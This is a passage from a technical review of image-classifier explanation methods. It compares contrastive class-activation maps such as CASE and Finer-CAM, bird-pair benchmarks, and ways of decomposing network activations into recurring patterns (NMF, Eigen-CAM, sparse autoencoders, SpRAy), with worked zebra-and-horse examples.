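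To test directly whether single parts distinguish the classes, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part with the same part from another class. On the collections with closely related classes, the evidence from the new part alone pointed to the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases, and to the original class in at most 0.5%. Many parts are therefore distinctive enough to identify a class by themselves, even when a classifier with access to the whole object wouldn't need them.

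For each prediction, IsoPartFormer computes how much more a part supports the chosen class than it supports the next three classes on average. A beak that matches all four species equally well adds nothing to this difference, even if it clearly shows that the animal is a bird.

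## Whether the map changes when the comparison class changes

Unlike IsoPartFormer, most attribution methods explain the score for a single class without comparing that class with others. Their maps can therefore highlight anything that raises the score, even if it raises the scores of similar classes just as much. For example, hooves may raise the "zebra" score a lot because they rule out goldfish and trucks, even though they don't separate a zebra from a horse the way stripes do.

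*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species were nearly identical and focused on the body. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) also reports that Grad-CAM often highlights features shared by a whole genus or family.

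### Why one class score is not enough

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the CAM map. To extend their point, suppose we add the same map, bright on the hooves and dark elsewhere, to the activation map of every class. All the scores rise equally, so no prediction changes, yet every class's map now highlights hooves. Subtracting the horse map from the zebra map removes the addition.

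Explaining the probability of a class instead of its score brings in a comparison. From the softmax formula, the gradient of the log probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \sum_{j \neq c} P_j \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

This compares class $c$ with every other class, giving the most weight to the most likely ones. The resulting map can be confusing if it ignores signs, because it marks evidence for and against $c$ in the same way. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a gradient map for "cat" that marks both a cat and the dog beside it. Removing the dog would make "dog" less likely and "cat" more likely, so the dog is evidence against "cat". When they used Integrated Gradients and kept the signs, the attributions summed to a positive number around the cat and a negative one around the dog.

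### Testing the two most likely classes

Early tests of class sensitivity compared the maps for the most and least likely classes. In *There and Back Again* (2020), Grad-CAM's two maps were negatively correlated. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) also found correlations near or below zero for Grad-CAM and for two methods that hide parts of the image. Guided Backprop did worst, producing almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed".

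Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, set a harder test than comparing a cat with a bed, which have little in common. They compared the maps for the two most likely classes. They took 1,000 validation images, kept those that the network classified correctly, and marked the top 5% of pixels in each map. Then they measured the share of marked pixels that the two maps had in common.

Williamson and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the median overlap is at least 50%. A method passes if a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the images by how far their overlap lies from 50%, rejects this hypothesis. They acknowledge that this standard is lenient. Two random sets of 5% would overlap by only 5% on average, so a method could pass with an overlap of 45%, nine times the amount expected by chance.

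The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. A value below 0.05 counts as a pass. CASE is the method Williamson and colleagues propose, and the others are Grad-CAM and four related CAM methods.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
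| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

The five existing methods failed in 10 of 20 cases. A p-value doesn't measure the size of the overlap, but a value of 1 in this test means the overlaps were clearly above 50%, rather than too close to 50% to tell. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is less clear-cut.

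DenseNet's good results depend on which layer the maps come from. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolution, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. When they switched to the final normalization layer, with about 1,050 active feature maps, every existing method except Score-CAM failed. They attribute the earlier success to a small set of highly selective features. But in the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier. Maps from that layer leave out most of the evidence, so they may differ between classes without showing what distinguishes the classes.

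The maps for two classes can overlap without being wrong. If one species has a red beak and another has a black one, the beak is the right place to look for both. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists differences between class maps under plausibility, because such differences help people understand the reasons for each class.

### How CASE removes shared evidence

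CASE changes the weights that Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps. It works as follows:

1. Find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target class $u$ on validation images. Williamson and colleagues use three, called the contrast set.
2. Calculate the gradient of the target score with respect to the feature maps, $g_u$, and the average gradient $\bar g$ of the contrast classes' scores.
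3. Subtract from $g_u$ its projection on $\bar g$, which is the part that points along the same line:

$$g_u^{\perp} = g_u - \frac{\langle g_u, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar g$$

4. Weight the feature maps by $g_u^{\perp}$, add them up and set negative values to zero. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, one for horse-like bodies and one for stripes. The gradient for "zebra" is $(3, 1)$, and the only contrast class, "horse", has the gradient $(4, -2)$, since stripes count against it. The inner product is $3 \times 4 + 1 \times (-2) = 10$ and the squared length of the horse gradient is $16 + 4 = 20$, so

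$$g_u^{\perp} = (3, 1) - \tfrac{10}{20}(4, -2) = (1, 2)$$

The weight of the body falls from 3 to 1, and the weight of the stripes rises from 1 to 2. For the "horse" map, with "zebra" as the contrast, the same calculation gives $(1, -3)$. The table applies these weights to two places in a photograph of a zebra.

| Place | Body, stripes | "Zebra", ordinary weights | "Horse", ordinary weights | "Zebra", CASE | "Horse", CASE |
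|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoof | 5, 0 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Flank | 3, 4 | 13 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

With the ordinary weights, the "zebra" and "horse" maps are both brightest on the hoof. With CASE, the "horse" map is still brightest on the hoof, but the "zebra" map is brightest on the flank.

The example also shows why CASE does well on the overlap test. The original gradients are 45 degrees apart, and the projected ones are 135. Whenever two classes are each other's only contrast, the projection turns an angle $\theta$ into $180° - \theta$, so the classes with the most similar gradients get the most opposite weights. A contrast set of three classes weakens this effect, but CASE still has an advantage that doesn't depend on finding the right part of the animal, and a method that drew a new random map for every class would also pass the test.

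Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did not differ significantly from the other methods. On ConvNeXt, CASE produced a larger drop (0.205) than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM, but did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM (0.192). On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) produced significantly larger drops than CASE (0.132). Williamson and colleagues suggest that removing shared features can reduce confidence more than removing distinctive ones.

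If the target gradient were nearly parallel to the contrast gradient, there would be nothing left for CASE to map. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none where this happened.

### Explaining the difference between two scores

CASE removes the direction of the contrast gradient regardless of that gradient's length, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two scores. In the example, the hoof raises "horse" by 20 and "zebra" by only 15, so it favours "horse", but CASE still gives it 5 in the "zebra" map.

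Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, explains the score difference $S_c - \gamma S_d$ between the target class $c$ and a similar class $d$. For Grad-CAM, this means subtracting the weights:

$$w_k^{c,d} = w_k^c - \gamma\, w_k^d$$

At full strength ($\gamma = 1$), the weights in the example are $(-1, 3)$. The hoof then scores $-5$, which the map displays as zero, and the flank scores 9. Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.6$ and average the weights over the three most similar classes, which keeps some shared evidence.

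To measure the effect, they mask the highest-scoring pixels and compare the fall in confidence for the two classes:

$$RD = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

The star marks the probability after masking. On a collection of 525 bird species, masking the top 5% of pixels gave a relative drop of 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. On CUB, the 200-species bird collection from the earlier experiments, the drops were 0.101 and 0.112. The gains are small but consistent across most methods and collections. The measure also resembles what Finer-CAM optimizes. The usual deletion measure, which is based only on the target class, hardly changed.

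### Bird pairs with a known difference

Neither overlap nor a drop in confidence shows whether a map highlights the feature that separates two classes. To test this, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from CUB, which lists 312 attributes such as "black crown" and marks the positions of body parts in each photograph. An earlier paper, *SCOUT* (2020), had also used differences between part attributes to decide which regions count as correct.

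To find which body parts distinguish two species, Kim and colleagues list the attributes that only one of the species has and match each attribute to one of seven body parts. If the species differ only in crown colour and wing pattern, the correct answer is the head and wing. They turn this answer into a mask by assigning each pixel to the nearest marked part. They keep only the 191 pairs that differ in at most three parts.

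They then make two maps, $s^A$ and $s^B$, from the same photograph, one for each species, and score every pixel by $|s^A - s^B|$. The result is an average precision, which is high if the pixels with the largest differences lie inside the mask and 100% for a perfect map.

| Method | All pairs | One part differs (31 pairs) | Two parts (64) | Three parts (96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-EM | 34.3 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
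| CAM | 29.6 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| CALM-ML | 27.3 | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Variance of gradients | 21.4 | 16.7 | 21.1 | 23.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 16.5 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 15.7 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| Gradient | 13.9 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 15.3 |

Even the best score is far from 100%. A random map would score roughly the share of pixels inside the mask, so some of the increase from one differing part to three probably comes from larger masks.

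CALM, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, changes the classifier itself. It treats the location $z$ of the deciding cue as an unknown and calculates

$$p(y, z \mid x) = p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y, z \mid x)$$

The map for class $y$ is $p(y, z \mid x)$, the probability that the cue is at $z$ and the class is $y$. At each location, the probabilities of all the classes add up to $p(z \mid x)$, so a larger share for one class leaves less for the others. If a hoof fits zebras and horses equally well, each class gets at most half of $p(z \mid x)$ at that location.

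This structure alone isn't enough. CALM-ML, trained only to predict the label, scored lower than CAM. CALM-EM also uses the network's current estimate of where the cue is as a training target for each location, and it beat CAM by 4.7 points. CALM-EM classified slightly better than the ordinary network on CUB (71.8% against 70.6%) but worse on ImageNet (70.4% against 74.5%).

The comparison with CAM doesn't isolate the quality of the maps, since CALM-EM is a different network and may rely more on the listed parts. CAM may also be at a disadvantage because the test subtracts finished maps that were scaled separately. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gives noisier results than subtracting the weights first. Subtraction can also fail for gradient maps that ignore signs. If changing the beak would raise one species' score and lower the other's by the same amount, both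 maps are equally bright there and the difference is zero, even though the beak is the right answer.

### Later results on similar species

*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) paired each CUB species with the one the network most often confused it with. The method divides the network's internal representation of a photograph into 49 cells and replaces cells with ones from photographs of the other species until the predicted label changes. It gives priority to swaps between matching parts, such as a head for a head. For a VGG network, changing the label took 3.9 swaps on average, compared with 5.5 for an earlier method without that priority.

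These swaps give more direct evidence than a heatmap because they change the label. But late-layer cells can contain information about other parts of the bird, so swapping the head may also transfer some information about the wing.

Vandenhende and colleagues also identified the attribute that contributed most to the first swap. The two species differ on that attribute in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for the earlier swapping method and 46.7% for SCOUT, which compares heatmaps. In the remaining quarter, the network may have used something else, or the procedure may have identified the wrong attribute.

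Zhang and colleagues compared their maps with the CUB attributes in a few examples. In one, the species differed most in three attributes, and the classifier relied mainly on the crest. Finer-CAM did not improve on Grad-CAM in some photographs, often ones the classifier got wrong.

The attribute lists are also incomplete. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) found that the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak have identical sets of most likely attributes in CUB, although a birdwatching website lists the Blue Grosbeak's larger beak as a way to tell them apart. If the CALM procedure used these sets, it would find no difference between the two species and produce an empty mask.

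A network does not have to use the beak, either. Tao and Shokri trained ten small networks on the same 60 photographs of the two species, and pairs of networks agreed on an average of only 58% of the test images. When training also directed the networks to the beak, agreement rose to 87%. The low agreement could mean that the networks had learned different rules, but some may have learned very little from so few photographs.

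So a low score on the bird pairs may mean that the map is wrong, or that it correctly shows that the network uses a cue the field guide doesn't mention, such as the branch the bird sits on. Editing first the beak and then the branch would help to tell which.

### Choosing the comparison

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps that explain why a classifier predicted A from maps that explain why it predicted A over B. For closely related classes, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* recommends asking why the classifier predicted one class instead of the closest alternative, so the answer depends on what that alternative is.

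Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph of an Andean Siskin, a small yellow bird. Grad-CAM highlighted its yellow neck and chest, but similar species also have yellow bodies. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when the comparison class was the Patagonian Sierra Finch, the head when it was the canary, and the back when it was the Bananaquit. All of these maps could be correct, but none shows what is distinctive about an Andean Siskin in general. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) found the same for dogs in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. Much of the evidence for "beagle" cancels against "English foxhound", but less cancels against "Rhodesian ridgeback".

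Williamson and colleagues found that using 1, 3, 5 or 10 contrast classes made little difference to CASE's overlap and confidence results. This doesn't show that the maps highlighted the same regions, since different regions can cause the same drop in confidence.

Where people look may also depend on which classes they are comparing. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses eye-tracking data from 25 people who were not bird experts. The participants studied photographs of two similar species, then had three seconds to classify a new photograph as one or the other. According to the paper, the particular pairs shown may have biased where participants looked.

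The comparison class also affects how much of the background the map highlights. Zhang and colleagues note that Finer-CAM suppresses background that the compared classes share. If the zebras in a dataset stand on grass and the horses stand in stables, comparing "zebra" with "horse" could highlight the grass as well as the stripes. Comparing "zebra" with an antelope from the same grassland should remove most of the grass from the map and leave the stripes.

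## Whether highlighted regions reduce to a few recurring patterns

A heatmap that highlights only a zebra's stripes describes one photograph. If stripes are distinctive of zebras, similar regions should be highlighted in most other zebra photographs too. To look for such repetition, researchers collect highlighted regions from many images and check whether a few basis patterns can approximate all of them. They can then check whether the patterns match object parts.

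Methods for finding recurring patterns usually work with a network's internal representation instead of raw pixels, because two patches of zebra flank rarely match pixel by pixel. A single feature map doesn't reliably isolate one pattern, since one filter often responds to several parts of an object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, give the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse.

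### How matrix factorization finds patterns

Suppose we pick three places in a zebra photograph and record how strongly three feature maps respond at each.

| Place | Black-and-white edges | Fine texture | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Leg in grass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Call this table $A$, with one row per place. Matrix factorization approximates it by a product, $A \approx HW$. Each row of $W$ is a pattern, and each row of $H$ lists how much of each pattern a place contains. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) looks for the best approximation in which neither $H$ nor $W$ has any negative entries:

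$$\min_{H \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \lVert A - HW \rVert_F^2$$

The expression on the right is the sum of the squared errors over all the entries of the table. In this example, two patterns are enough to bring it to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first pattern is striped coat and the second is grass. The flank region contains two units of the coat pattern, the grass region contains two units of the grass pattern, and the leg region contains one unit of each.

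Principal component analysis (PCA) also needs only two components here, but it requires them to be at right angles to each other and allows negative numbers. Apart from their lengths, it finds these:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

PCA's first component mixes all the features, and its second is edges minus green. To describe the flank, PCA adds two units of green with the first component and subtracts them with the second. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, point out that such cancellation makes individual components hard to interpret. NMF can't subtract, so it can't use a pattern with a lot of green to describe a place that has none. It therefore tends to split images into parts that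 sum to the whole.

The pieces NMF finds are not necessarily parts of the object, though. If coat and grass always appeared together in the same proportions, NMF could represent both with one pattern instead of separating them.

### Deep Feature Factorization

Collins and colleagues ran a set of related photographs through VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and applied NMF to the activations of its last convolutional layer. These activations are never negative because the network sets negative values to zero. Each position in each photograph became a row of $A$. Rearranging a column of $H$ into the original grid gave a heatmap of one pattern for each photograph.

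These heatmaps show where the network's activations are similar across photographs. They don't use a class score, so they can mark a recurring region that has no effect on the label.

To test whether the patterns correspond to body parts, Collins and colleagues split photographs of cows and horses into three patterns per class. They looked at the heatmaps of five of the roughly 140 images, then named the patterns. The table gives the overlap between each pattern and the annotated part as a share of the area they cover together. For comparison, it also includes a model that other researchers trained to outline parts.

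| Part | Cow, NMF | Cow, trained on parts | Horse, NMF | Horse, trained on parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.5% | 41.6% | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| Neck and torso | 59.5% | 61.0% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Legs | 21.6% | 31.0% | 28.9% | 38.2% |

For cows, the patterns came close to the trained model on two of the three parts, although the network had received no part outlines. The gap was larger for horses.

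The low scores for legs are partly due to coarse heatmaps, but the cutoff also matters. In their tests on another image collection, Collins and colleagues kept the top quarter of the heatmap values for each pattern. Under that rule, a part that fills 5% of the image can't score above 20%, even if the region covers it completely. A random quarter of the image would score about 16% for a torso that fills 30% of it, which gives a rough baseline for chance. The scores of 55% to 60% for neck and torso are well above that.

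Other patterns did not correspond to whole parts. For motorbikes, two of the three patterns were the top and the bottom of the wheels. With four patterns instead of three, one marked people, who aren't part of a motorbike but appear in 60% of the photographs.

Even a perfect match with parts wouldn't make the patterns distinctive, since horses, cows and zebras all have heads, torsos and legs.

### A single component without a class

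*Eigen-CAM* takes the same idea to its simplest form. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, use one image at a time and keep only the first principal component of the last convolutional layer's activations. If $v_1$ is that component, the heatmap is

$$M = A v_1$$

When the activations contain no negative numbers, the first component can be written without them too, so mixed signs are a problem only in later components. The first component's map is then the same, up to scale, as the one NMF would give for a single image and a single pattern. In the zebra example, $v_1$ is proportional to $(1, 1, 1)$, and the flank, the leg and the grass all get the same score.

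Eigen-CAM's formula doesn't refer to a class, yet its maps locate objects well. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin drew a box around the largest highlighted region in each ImageNet validation image and compared it with the annotated box. Eigen-CAM had an error rate of 47.7% with VGG-16 and 53.0% with AlexNet, an older CNN, while Grad-CAM had 56.5% and 71.2%. With ResNet-101, CAM did better than Eigen-CAM, at 48.3% against 55.3%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the figures for the other methods cover only images that the network classified correctly, and the cutoff for Eigen-CAM's highlighted regions varied from 5% to 15% of the maximum depending on the network.

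A method can therefore find the object without using the class score, so good localization is weak evidence that a heatmap shows what separates one class from another. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also altered two photographs slightly so that VGG-16 mislabeled them. They count it as robustness that the Eigen-CAM maps hardly changed, but a map that stays the same when the label changes can't explain the label.

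### Weighting activations by attribution

To find the patterns behind a particular class, we have to bring the class score back in. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, do this before they factorize:

1. Take up to 60 validation images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not the label is right.
2. Record the activations at a hidden layer and compute an attribution score for each position.
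3. Set negative scores to zero and multiply the activations at each position by its score.
4. Apply NMF with six components.
5. For each component, search all 50,000 validation images for the crops whose activations are most similar to it.

Multiplying a row of $A$ by its attribution score $r_i$ doesn't change which pattern fits it best, but it weights the row's squared error by $r_i^2$. If the flank has a score of 1, the leg 0.5 and the grass 0, their squared errors get weights of 1, 0.25 and 0. The grass row then has no influence, though a grass pattern could still enter through the leg. Mistakes in the attribution also carry over to the six components. If the method marks the white fence in many photographs, the fence can get its own component.

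To test the result, Herdt and Otero Baguer stacked the best crop for each of the six components into one image and gave it to the network. They then repeated the test using only crops from images that the network had not assigned to the class. For example, the "basketball" crops came from images labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, and the network labelled the combination "basketball". The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes passed when the components came from the last convolutional layer.

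| Network | Crops from any image | Crops only from images assigned to other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet34 | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 72.8% | 42.9% |

Guessing would succeed for only 0.1% of classes, so six components usually capture enough of what the network needs. The ResNet50 figures fell to 56.3% and 30.0% when the components came from an earlier layer.

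The last layer has an advantage in this test because a ResNet computes the class scores directly from that layer's average activations. Crops chosen because they produce similar activations are therefore likely to produce the same class, whatever they show. The test supports the claim that the components are faithful to the network, but it doesn't use part annotations, so it can't establish whether the components are object parts.

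The components are also not always distinctive. Those for "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" looked almost identical. When Herdt and Otero Baguer gave the network the six malamute crops, it assigned a probability of 0.37 to "Eskimo dog", 0.16 to "Siberian husky" and only 0.14 to "Alaskan malamute". They interpreted the components as showing a more generic dog.

They therefore added a comparison class by training a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one breed from those that support the other. They then weighted the activations by the classifier's output instead of the attribution scores. The new malamute crops raised the probability of "Alaskan malamute" to 0.50. A linear classifier's weights are a filter, not a pattern, so this step could give weight to suppressors.

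Other researchers connect the factorization to the classifier in different ways. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes CRAFT, which applies NMF to crops from images assigned to one class, then estimates how much each component matters to the output. According to *FACE* (2025), ordinary NMF favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, which need not separate the classes. For example, if grass varies more than stripes across zebra photographs, NMF may use several components for grass. FACE adds a term to the factorization that ties it to the classifier's predictions.

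### Sparse dictionaries

Six components can't cover everything a network represents. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of patterns but uses only some of them for each patch:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the network's internal representation of a patch, $z$ lists how much of each dictionary pattern the patch contains, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$ that pushes most of its entries to zero. As in NMF, the amounts can't be negative, but the patterns can contain negative numbers, so they can still partly cancel each other out.

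"A few patterns" now means a few per region. Describing a zebra's flank might take only a handful of dictionary entries, while describing all zebra photographs together might take hundreds.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a dictionary of 16,384 patterns with older methods. They used the vision transformer DINOv3 to learn the patterns from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Then they checked whether single patterns matched annotated regions, such as people or toilets, in another collection. For each kind of region, they used the pattern that predicted it best.

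| Method | Mean average precision | Share of region types with a precision of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the patterns | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |

The sparse autoencoder clearly did best, but for almost three quarters of the region types, no single pattern reached 0.3. The autoencoder also had many more patterns than PCA, which makes a good match more likely. That can't fully explain its lead, since k-means had just as many clusters and did worst.

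In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a CNN to tell 70 families of aircraft apart, with 92.2% accuracy, and learned a dictionary of 8,192 patterns from its last feature layer. The dictionary covered all 49 patches of each image, whether or not an attribution method would have highlighted them.

Sharma chose eight patterns that looked interpretable and named each one from the 50 patches that activated it most. Their main themes included landing gear, cabin windows, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings, but none matched a single part cleanly. One pattern mostly marked rear landing gear but also marked engines, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. It seems to combine a part with a class, so the name "landing gear" describes it only partly.

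He then blurred the patch that activated each pattern most and compared the effect with blurring a random patch in the same image.

| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the chosen patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the chosen patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
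| Remove the pattern from the representation everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random pattern everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The chosen patches matter much more to the classifier than random ones. But random patches can fall on sky or runway, so part of the difference may arise because the aircraft matters more than the background. Comparing the chosen patches with other patches on the aircraft would be a stricter test.

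Removing the pattern itself had little effect. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several patterns and places. So a region can matter to the classifier even when the pattern that led us to it accounts for only a small part of its importance.

A pattern's location can also mislead. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes "Elsewhere" patterns in DINO, which are active on patches away from the animal, but only if the animal is in the picture. They were among the three most important patterns for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat. When the researchers masked parts of the image to see which ones the pattern depended on, the resulting map differed from the map of where the pattern was active. A reader who saw the active patches highlighted would conclude that the network recognises rabbits by their background.

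### Clustering whole heatmaps

The methods so far split each image into pieces. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their study of the horse watermark, sorts whole heatmaps into groups instead. They compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrink each map to 20 by 20 cells, and link it to the maps most similar to it. The links form a network, described by the matrix

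$$L = D - W$$

In this formula, $W$ records which maps are linked, and $D$ records how many links each map has. If the maps fall into three groups with no links between the groups, exactly three eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so Lapuschkin and colleagues look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.

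The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for the class "horse" formed four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, the watermark in portrait photographs, and the watermark in landscape photographs. The neural network's horse heatmaps formed a single group.

The neural network's heatmaps for the class "aeroplane" had unusually large eigengaps, and in one small group of these heatmaps, the relevance was concentrated along the top and bottom edges of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had not noticed this when they previously looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

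The edges came from how they had prepared the images. The network needs square inputs, so they scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the missing area by repeating the border pixels, and cropped the result to the central 227 by 227 pixels. For a 4:3 landscape photograph, strips of repeated border make up about 15% of the input. When the photograph shows an aeroplane in the sky, these strips are smooth and blue.

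They tested this explanation by filling the area in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score on average. Random noise lowered it most, and uniform sky blue lowered it less than random colours did. On photographs without aeroplanes, smooth strips raised the score compared with noise or mirrored image content. The effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides.

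These changes in the score confirm that the network used the strips. The strips are an extreme case of a recurring pattern that isn't an object part, since they weren't in the original photographs. They still carried class information in this collection because aeroplanes often appear against a clear sky.

SpRAy is well suited to finding such artefacts because it compares relevance at fixed positions, and borders always appear in the same place, as watermarks nearly always do. It may not group together heatmaps that all highlight a horse's head, because the head can be anywhere in the image.

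### How many patterns, and who names them

In most of these methods, the researcher chooses the number of patterns, which largely determines what they look like. In photographs of a gymnast, Collins and colleagues found that a single pattern covered most of her body. Two patterns separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and four added the beam. With one pattern, NMF can also mark the background instead of the object.

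We can't use the approximation error to choose the number of patterns, because it never increases when we allow more of them. In the zebra example, three patterns with one feature map each would reproduce the table exactly without explaining anything. Collins and colleagues instead measured how well each pattern matched the closest annotated part, and usually got the best results with three to five patterns. But that number depends on the annotations. If nobody has annotated ankles and thighs separately, a pattern that covers only the ankle gets a low score because it is compared with the whole leg.

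*Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) chooses the number using the classes. For each number of patterns $k$ from 6 to 16, the method computes

$$\text{Score}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} D_i - \lambda P_k$$

To get $D_i$, it calculates what share of the patches that contain most of pattern $i$ come from the pattern's most common class. The penalty $P_k$ applies when the class-specific patterns cover some classes much better than others. This favours patterns that separate classes, which is closer to what "distinctive" means. But if we choose $k$ to make the patterns class-specific, we can't count their specificity as a discovery unless we check it on new images.

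Naming the patterns also involves choice. Collins and colleagues labelled some patterns automatically by listing every part that a pattern covered by more than half, then scored the pattern against the whole list. One elephant pattern became "torso/back/head". Almost any region on the animal can be named this way, so having a name is weak evidence that a pattern is a part.

Sharma named the patterns after their 50 strongest patches, which are about 0.1% of the roughly 49,000 patches in his test set of about 1,000 images. Weaker activations could look quite different. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that naming a pattern after its top patches works only when the pattern depends on what is in those patches, which isn't the case for the "Elsewhere" patterns.

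He also chose the eight patterns partly because they were interpretable, and acknowledges that they may not represent the rest of the dictionary. Estimating how many of the 8,192 patterns are parts would require a random sample, named by people who don't know which patterns the researchers expected to be meaningful.

### The comparison with unmarked regions

Finding that six patterns approximate the highlighted regions of zebra photographs very well would tell us little about highlighting if six patterns approximated all other regions equally well. Network activations are repetitive in general. In experiments by Beattie and colleagues, PCA with 256 components accounted for about 71% of the variation among ordinary ImageNet patches, which no attribution method had selected.

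To learn whether highlighted regions are special, we would need to run the same decomposition on three other sets of regions:

- regions of the same size and shape from unmarked parts of the same photographs
- regions from random places
- highlighted regions from photographs of other classes, such as horses

If the highlighted regions could be described with fewer patterns than the unmarked ones, or matched object parts better, the heatmaps would be picking out something unusually regular. Recurring zebra patterns would still not be distinctive of zebras if they fitted the horse regions just as well.

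None of the studies above reports this full comparison. The table shows the closest each came.

| Study | What they decomposed | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | All activations | Other layers, networks and numbers of patterns |
| Herdt and Otero Baguer | Activations weighted by attribution | Crops from images assigned to other classes; a second class as contrast |
| Sharma | All patches | Blurring random patches; removing random patterns |
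| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Whole heatmaps | The original images, 20 classes and two classifiers |

When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the original horse photographs instead of the heatmaps, the separate watermark groups disappeared, and the photographs were arranged by scene and colour. So the watermark groups came from what the classifier used and not simply from similarities between the photographs. The result was less clear-cut for aeroplanes, because clustering the photographs also separated aeroplanes in the sky from those on the ground. Only clustering the heatmaps separated out the images with relevance along the edges.

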